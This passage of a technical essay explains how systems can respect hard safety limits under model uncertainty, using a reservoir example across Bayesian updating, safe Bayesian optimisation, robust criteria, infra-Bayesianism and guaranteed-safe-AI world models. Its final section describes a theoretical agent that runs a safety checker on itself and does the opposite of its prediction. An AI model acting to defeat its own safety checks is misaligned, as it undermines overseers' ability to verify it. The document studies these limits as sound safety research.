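Data help the operator learn which model is right only if they are more probable under one model than under the other. If A and B differ only about years when snow lies late, a century of records from other years does not change the weight on B. A weight of 0.5 per cent after those records would still be the operator's original opinion.

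A single flood in a year of late snow would almost settle which model is right. A surge of 18 m is about 3,000 times more probable under B than under A, so it would raise B's weight from 0.5 to 94 per cent. A surge of 10 m would reduce B's weight to about 0.0002 per cent, and with α at 0.001, the operator could then drop B from the cautious set and store 85.35 m in later years.

The operator can learn this at 77.35 m, and has to give up the extra 8 m of water for only that one year. An operator who averaged the models and kept the water at 84.9 m would get the same information, but would probably flood the town if B were true. Caution is valuable here partly because it lowers the risk of a flood while the operator is still finding out which model is right.

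The reservoir is an easy case because the surge is visible at any water level. Finding the highest tolerable dose of a drug is harder, because very small doses may reveal little about the limit, and the informative doses are close to it, where a mistake does harm.

### Approaching a limit in small steps

Safe Bayesian optimisation is a method for problems like this. The best-known version, SafeOpt, dates from 2015, and researchers have used it or its variants to tune controllers, automate deep brain stimulation and teach robots. The function f(x), which might measure a patient's comfort at setting x, is unknown, but the system can try a setting and get a noisy measurement of f(x) there. The limit is that f(x) must not fall below a threshold h at any setting the system tries.

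The system needs some settings known to be safe to start from, and an assumption about how quickly f can change. Suppose a dose of 10 mg gives a comfort score of exactly 8, the threshold is 5, and the score can fall by at most 2 for each extra milligram. Any dose up to 11.5 mg is then safe. If the system tries 11.5 mg and the score is 6, it can go on to 12 mg. But if the score can really fall by 4 per milligram, it could be as low as 2 at 11.5 mg, so the first step could breach the limit.

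SafeOpt also fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting. It treats

μ(x) − βσ(x)

as the lowest plausible value of f(x). From these lower bounds and the limit on how fast f can change, it works out which settings are safe. Among those, it considers the ones that might be best and the ones that might reveal further safe settings, and tries whichever is most uncertain. It can find only the best setting that it can reach through safe steps, so it may miss a better one on the far side of a dangerous region.

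SafeOpt's guarantee depends on making β large enough. The usual formula for β is B plus a term for measurement noise, where B is an upper limit on the norm of f. The norm measures, roughly, how large and irregular f is by the standards of the chosen statistical model. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction (2023)* gives the case without noise, in which β equals B and SafeOpt never breaches the limit if B is correct. Suppose, in this case, that the estimate at some setting is 6, the standard deviation is 0.4 and the threshold is 5. If B is 2, the lowest plausible value is 5.2 and the system may try the setting, but raising B to 3 lowers that value to 4.8 and rules the setting out.

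Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that B is very hard to derive from what an engineer would reasonably know. As far as they could tell, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used a rule of thumb for β instead, which removes the theoretical guarantee. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), cites experiments in which an invalid B led to significant safety violations. It concludes that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms whose safety depends on B are safe in practice.

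Fiedler and colleagues' own algorithm, LoSBO, bases safety only on the greatest rate at which f can change, as in the example with the dose. An engineer is more likely to know this rate than the norm because it has a physical meaning, but they still have to know it before the first trial. LoSBO is also least useful where a limit has a cliff edge, as flooding did at Fukushima Daiichi, because the greatest rate of change is then so high that the system can hardly move.

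*PACSBO (2024)* drops the assumption that the user knows a tight bound B on the norm, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm from data. At each step, the 2025 paper's algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements and calculates the norm of each. It discards a few of the largest norms and uses the largest one left as B, unless a neural network's estimate or the value from the previous step is higher. With 64 random functions, the algorithm can discard one norm and B will still, with 99 per cent confidence, have at least a 90 per cent probability of being high enough. As measurements accumulate, the random functions get closer to the real one and the estimate improves.

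They tested the algorithm on simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum, and report better performance and safety than the state of the art. Their safety proof assumes that the real function's norm is drawn from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. The user no longer has to state B, but must accept that the real function is typical of those the program generates. If comfort falls between two tested doses with a sharpness that is rare among the random functions, the estimate of B can be too low, and this may not show in the measurements until the system tries a dose in between.

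## When the truth lies outside every candidate model

The guarantees for learning systems all require the truth to be among the candidates in some form. For example, Bengio and colleagues' bound on overlooked harm needs a cut-off smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. If the true theory isn't a candidate, its prior is zero and no cut-off is small enough. More data can't help, because Bayes' rule updates a theory's probability by multiplying it, so a probability of zero stays zero. Neither model A (rain only) nor model B (rain with snowmelt) includes a landslide into the reservoir, so that possibility will never gain any probability.

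### Where the evidence leads

The updating continues anyway and usually settles on something. To say what, statisticians use relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a model q is from a process p:

R(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y and the logarithm is natural. It is zero only if p and q agree. If p generates the data, it is also the average rate at which the logarithm of the odds moves against q and towards p.

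Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, show that when the truth is not among the candidate models, the posterior concentrates near the models with the smallest relative entropy from it. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives a simple version for a finite list of models. This version requires every model to have nonzero prior probability and finite relative entropy from the truth, and one model to be closer to the truth than the rest. With infinitely many models, the result needs further assumptions, as Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) show in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*.

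The model closest to the truth can predict rare breaches poorly. Suppose the operator keeps the water at 85 m, so that a surge above 15 m overflows the dam. The operator has two new candidate models, D and E, both of which are wrong.

| Surge | True frequency | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 m | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 10 to 15 m | 49% | 49.99% | 29% |
| Above 15 m | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |

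E gives the correct risk of overflow, while D understates it a hundredfold. But D's relative entropy from the truth is 0.036 and E's is 0.089, so the evidence favours D. In a typical run of a hundred floods, the 99 ordinary ones multiply the odds on D by about 19,000 and the one large surge divides them by 100, so the operator's odds on D end up about 190 times higher than at the start. Bayes' rule has worked properly, because D is the better forecaster of surges in general, but the operator cares about overflow.

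### A penalty for distance from the models

Economists have worked out how a decision maker might use models while believing that all of them are wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call the models on the list structured, because somebody has scientific reasons for them. Every other probability distribution is an unstructured model. Nobody believes in these, but they represent the ways in which the structured models could be mistaken. If u(x) is the score of plan x, which depends on the surge, the value of the plan is

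V(x) = min over p of { E_p[u(x)] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }.

Q is the list of structured models, and c(p, q) is a penalty that is zero only when p equals q. We can imagine an opponent who chooses the process p to make the plan score badly, but incurs a larger penalty the further p is from the nearest structured model.

This formula follows from axioms about two rankings of plans. The first ranks one plan above another only if it does better with every structured model as the starting point, allowing for errors in each, so it leaves many pairs unranked. The second determines what the decision maker does and has to rank every pair. It must follow the first ranking where that ranks a pair, and must otherwise prefer a certain outcome to an uncertain one. Ordinary worst-case planning is the special case where the penalty is infinite for every model that is neither on the list nor a mixture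 of models on it. Someone who plans that way acts as if the list were complete, even if they know it is not.

The most convenient penalty is κ times relative entropy, where κ is a positive number and a smaller κ means more fear of error. The formula then becomes

V(x) = min over q in Q of −κ log E_q[exp(−u(x)/κ)],

which uses only the structured models, so nobody has to search through the others.

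For the reservoir, the score is the water level, minus 75 if the dam overflows, and κ is 25. A 1 per cent risk of overflow now counts as a loss of 4.4 instead of 0.75. With A as the only structured model, the best level falls from 85.35 m to 84.0 m. At that level, the risk of overflow is 0.13 per cent under A, and the opponent's best choice raises it to 2.6 per cent. With both A and B on the list, the best level falls from 77.35 m to 76.0 m. Guarding against misspecification therefore lowers the best level by about 1.4 m in either case, while adding B to the list lowers it by 8 m.

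Choosing κ takes judgement. Hansen and Sargent warn that focusing only on bad outcomes can lead to extreme policies that do poorly in normal conditions, and that relying only on best guesses ignores possibilities worth considering. Like any penalty, the criterion also puts revenue and flooding on one scale, so a high enough water price would still outweigh the risk of a flood.

A decision maker may trust some parts of a model more than others. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, let a researcher state the trusted parts as constraints that the opponent must respect, and penalise relative entropy for the rest. The reservoir operator could fix the average surge at 10 m, which the records support well, and leave the shape of the curve open, but fixing the average would be a mistake if the records omit snow.

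They also point out that criteria of this family bound performance under any process. For the reservoir plan of 84.0 m, the average score is at least 83.4 − 25R, where R is the relative entropy of the real process from A. If one flood in a hundred follows B and the rest follow A, R is at most 0.08 and the score is at least 81.4. If every flood follows B, R is 8 and the bound is about −117, which is true but useless because the score can't fall below 9 anyway.

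### A ball around the model

A hard limit needs a fixed requirement instead of a penalty. The operator can define the uncertainty set as every process within relative entropy r of the model (a ball of radius r) and require the risk of breach to be at most ε for each one.

The worst process in the ball is easy to find. The opponent gets the most risk for a given relative entropy by scaling up the probabilities of all the breaching outcomes by one factor and scaling down the rest by another. If the model gives a breach probability of q, the highest probability P in the ball therefore satisfies

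P log(P/q) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/(1 − q)) = r.

With q at 0.1 per cent and r at 0.05, P is about 2.3 per cent. The first term is 0.072 and the second is −0.022. The same radius has very different effects on other probabilities.

| Breach probability on the model | Highest probability within radius 0.05 | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 1.3 times |
| 1% | 5.5% | 5.5 times |
| 0.1% | 2.3% | 23 times |
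| One in a million | 0.64% | 6,400 times |
| 0 | 0 | none |

A radius of 0.05 is not large. If the real process were at the edge of the ball, it would take about 60 floods on average for the data to favour it over the model by 20 to 1. An operator with a few decades of records therefore can't rule out that a modelled risk of 0.1 per cent is really 2.3 per cent.

*Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) notes that relative entropy gives tight bounds for ordinary probabilities, but uses a generalisation of it, Rényi divergence, for rare events. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) gives part of the reason. When a model parameter changes slightly, the usual bound on the change in a typical prediction depends on the variance of a certain quantity, whereas the bound for a rare event depends on that quantity's extremes. A model's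 typical predictions can therefore be robust to small parameter changes even when its predictions of rare events, which matter for a hard limit, are not.

When planning, the operator can replace the ball with a stricter limit on the risk under the model itself. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Hu and Hong showed in 2013 that a chance constraint over such a ball is equivalent to an ordinary one with a different permitted risk. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) adds that a search over a single number finds the new permitted risk, so the robust problem is hardly more difficult than the original. To keep the risk at the reservoir within 1 per cent throughout a ball around A, the operator needs the following levels.

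| Radius | Risk permitted under A | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 85.35 m |
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 84.1 m |
| 0.05 | 1 in 40,000 | 81.9 m |
| 0.1 | 1 in 6 million | 79.8 m |
| 0.2 | 1 in 130 billion | 76.5 m |

A radius of 0.1 is enough to include the process in which one flood in a hundred follows B. At 79.8 m, the overall risk then stays well below 1 per cent, but the risk in the floods with snow is about 14 per cent. The lower rows also depend on the far tail of A's bell curve, where the operator has no data.

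The zero in the last row of the earlier table is a more serious problem. Suppose the largest surge in the operator's model is 20 m. At a level of 80 m, the model then gives overflow a probability of exactly zero. Any process that allows an overflow has infinite relative entropy from this model, because the sum contains the logarithm of a positive number divided by zero. So although the method can raise small positive probabilities, every process in the ball still gives overflow zero probability, however large the radius. A landslide that causes a surge of 24 m is outside every such ball.

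Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues trace this to one of their axioms, which requires indifference between two plans if every structured model gives them the same result with certainty. Dropping the axiom allows other measures of distance, such as total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. A total-variation ball of radius 0.5 per cent around a model with no overflow contains processes with a 0.5 per cent risk of overflow. But the opponent can put that 0.5 per cent on a surge of any size, so lowering the water no longer reduces the worst-case risk unless somebody limits how big a surge can be. With a radius above 1 per cent, even an empty reservoir fails to meet the risk limit.

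### Fear that fades as the model succeeds

An operator might reasonably worry less about a model that has predicted well for a long time. Lanzani, in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, makes this precise. His decision maker updates the weights on the structured models by Bayes' rule and averages over them, but allows an opponent to distort each one, as in the criterion above. The degree of concern, which corresponds to 1/κ, is

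(log-likelihood ratio) / (c × number of observations).

The log-likelihood ratio compares how well the best structured model fits the data with how well the best model in a much wider class fits them, and c is a positive constant. The concern tends to zero if one of the structured models is right, and to 0.05/c if the best of them has a relative entropy of 0.05 from the truth.

Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c, this rule has two properties. Even if all the models are wrong, the long-run average payoff is at least roughly what the decision maker could have guaranteed whatever happened. And if some model is nearly right, the decision maker loses little more than a Bayesian with a correct model might. Maximising expected utility without any concern for misspecification lacks the first property in many problems, and permanent worst-case planning lacks the second. Rules that react much more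 or much less strongly to a poor fit also fail in at least some problems.

The rule suits a central bank better than a dam. Its guarantee concerns an average over an unlimited future, which a single flood does not change. Lanzani also assumes that no structured model rules out anything that can happen, so the guarantee does not cover the landslide. Because rain-only records fit A very well, the operator would be least worried when the snow came, and the water would be close to 85.35 m.

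A system that adjusts its caution according to how well its models explain the data may never settle on one policy. In Lanzani's account of monetary policy, the bank's models explain the results of a cautious policy well, so the bank becomes less concerned that they are wrong and adopts a more aggressive policy. The models explain the results of that policy badly, so the bank returns to caution. In the same cycle, a system controlling a reservoir could return to caution because of floods that its models failed to predict.

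### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Another approach is to make weaker claims. The hypothesis "no surge exceeds 25 m" doesn't specify how likely different surges are or what causes them. An operator who accepts it can store 75 m without an overflow as long as every surge stays within 25 m, whether it comes from rain, snow or an unknown mechanism.

A hypothesis like this corresponds to a credal set, a closed, convex set of probability distributions. (Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member.) The decision maker judges a plan by its worst average result over the set. They can hold several such hypotheses, give them ordinary probabilities and learn which is right, while leaving the details within each one open.

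Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy, Alexander Appel and others have developed since 2020, extends this idea to systems that learn. The system averages over possibilities when it has a basis for weighting them, and otherwise assumes the worst case. Infra-Bayesianism also changes the rule for updating. Each member of the set has a probability distribution, a scale and an offset, and a plan's value under that member is scale × average result + offset. Suppose one member gives dry and wet years equal chances, and the plan earns 80 in a dry year. After a wet year, the member's scale falls to 0.5 and its offset rises to 40, the amount the dry year contributed to the plan's original value. Without the offset, an observation could change which member is worst and lead the system to abandon a plan that was best when the system made it.

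*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first working infra-Bayesian agent. In one test, the agent repeatedly chose between two slot machines. The first paid out with a probability between 30 and 70 per cent, and the second between 40 and 80 per cent, but the probabilities could change every time. The agent always picked the second, which guaranteed at least a 40 per cent chance of a payout. It would have done so even if the first had kept paying more, because an adversary could then lower the first machine's odds. A Bayesian agent with all its weight on one possibility might choose either machine, though one with a uniform prior would also choose the second.

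The trap experiment shows more about hard limits. One machine pays 1 with a probability of 70 per cent and the other with 30 per cent, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A safe world has only these payouts, but in a risky world the agent also sometimes loses 1,000 when it pulls the better machine. The published losses imply that this happens on 1 per cent of pulls and that a run has 100 pulls. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worse of the two worlds. In the table, regret is the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knew everything.

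| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The mistaken Bayesian keeps pulling the trapped machine because it values a pull at about 0.6 (0.7 minus a 1 per cent chance of an expected loss of 10), still twice the value of the other machine. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this, but in the mostly safe worlds it gives up nearly all the extra reward from the better machine.

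The experiment tests a bad prior rather than a missing hypothesis, because every agent's hypotheses included both kinds of world. If the real danger had been a trap in the worse machine, the infra-Bayesian agent would have triggered it. Aryal and colleagues also note that their program handles only small sets of hypotheses and single-step decisions.

### Can a system learn with partial hypotheses?

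Weaker hypotheses are of little use if nobody can compute with them. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) study whether such computation is tractable in a repeated game. An adversary fixes one hypothesis from a known class without telling the learner which. In each round, the learner chooses an action, the hypothesis gives a credal set of possible outcome distributions for that action, and the adversary picks any distribution from the set. The learner then sees the outcome and collects a reward.

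The learner's benchmark is the best worst-case reward available to someone who knows the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. This is easier to match than the best reward in hindsight. Kosoy and Pathak find a method that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that the computation stays manageable as the problem grows. Its total shortfall over T rounds is proportional to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can do better than √T in general. The result applies when each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the action to the average outcome, and the actions and outcomes lie in balls. They also show that several small generalisations are NP-hard, like the robust planning without rectangular sets discussed earlier, so this case may be close to the limit of what is practical.

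A small total shortfall does not prevent breaches. Over 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, and a loss of 100 could be a hundred small losses or one flood. The simpler of the two learners is also optimistic. It keeps a set of outcomes it treats as possible, which starts small and grows as data arrive, and picks the action whose worst case in that set is best. If the set contains no outcomes for an action, the learner tries that action to find out. A reservoir operator could therefore use such a learner only to choose among levels already known to be safe.

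One of the hypotheses also still has to be true. "No surge exceeds 25 m" is a much weaker claim than model A, which makes it much more likely to be true. But it is false if landslides produce surges averaging 24 m with a standard deviation of 2 m, because about 31 per cent of those would exceed 25 m.

### A world model that overstates the danger

The proposal for guaranteed safe AI applies this idea to proofs about AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues define such a system as one with a quantitative guarantee produced from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which supplies a proof or a bound on the risk. They require the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to include more than could actually happen. For example, a model might allow every surge up to 25 m, in any order. It would include sequences of floods that could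 never occur, so a verifier would reject some safe plans. But if the model allows everything that can happen in the real world, a plan that stays within the limit in every case the model allows will also stay within it in the real world.

The main objection is that nobody knows how to check that condition. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research aim, but says sound abstractions of physical laws are still hard to construct. For the reservoir, somebody would have to survey every slope above the water and think of everything else that could raise the level.

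Having AI write the models doesn't remove the difficulty. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) examined formal models that language models wrote of games and other situations. Of 135 game models, 134 passed a mechanical audit, but only 28 exactly matched the reference version. The choice of game predicted agreement with the reference better than the choice of language model did, so the hard part seems to be deciding how to represent a situation. The cases were small and symbolic, and human validation of some results was incomplete.

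The direction of the errors matters for a model that is supposed to overstate danger. In the games, the language models tended to add structure that wasn't there. An extra move for an opponent would make a safety proof more cautious, but an extra escape route for the system would make it less cautious. In open-ended situations, most of the language models left out relevant structure, such as a person the decision affects. Omissions like this are the dangerous kind of error, and the situations in which people want guarantees are probably more like the open-ended ones.

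Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy relies on beliefs that might be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Their criticism of testing gives this answer some support. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers might become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Testing therefore also depends on a model of the world, which the tester may never write down. Dalrymple and colleagues add that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is fair, but the designer of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had better theory than anyone in the 1870s and relied on it too much.

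A model that overstates the danger is also easier to validate, because it needs only a bound that no surge exceeds, rather than the right probability for every surge. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes another approach, in which a system refines its model and verifies its plans together, measures the error of the simplified model and corrects deviations as it finds them. The method is unfinished, and it seems most promising where the system can measure the errors safely, which is hardest for rare disasters.

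### What no checker can do

Even if the world model is perfect, the verifier has limits. Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation, concerns properties that depend only on what a program does, not on its code. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply this to AI agents that can write and run programs. Their main construction is an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. The agent is dangerous exactly when the harmless program finishes. A perfect safety checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do that. For any checker that always gives an answer, they also construct an agent that runs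 the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

The question is answerable in principle for real computers, because their memory and time are limited. Franco and Gershenson show that it is then PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-hard problems mentioned earlier, even for someone with a full description of the agent.

These results rule out a checker that blocks all the dangerous programs and no others, but they allow one that also blocks some harmless programs. The simplest example blocks everything. A more useful checker would approve a reservoir-control program only if its last instruction reduces any target level above 77.35 m to 77.35 m, and nothing afterwards can change that level. Checking this only requires reading the end of the program. The checker would refuse a program without this instruction that reached 77 m by some long calculation,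 even if the result could never be higher. Rice's theorem doesn't apply because the checker examines the program's code rather than its behaviour, so two programs that behave identically can get different verdicts.

A checker can give each program a fixed number of steps and refuse any that hasn't finished by then. Such checkers always refuse some safe programs. In Franco and Gershenson's construction, no procedure can even list all the safe cases, so a checker that never approves a dangerous one must fail to approve infinitely many safe ones. This matters less if engineers can write their programs in a form that the checker accepts.

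Approving programs one at a time is not enough either, because Franco and Gershenson show that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Two reservoirs on the same river could each release an amount of water that the town can cope with, but flood it if both release on the same day. A checker could require the two controllers to stay under a combined limit, but the engineer who sets that limit has to know how much water the river can carry.
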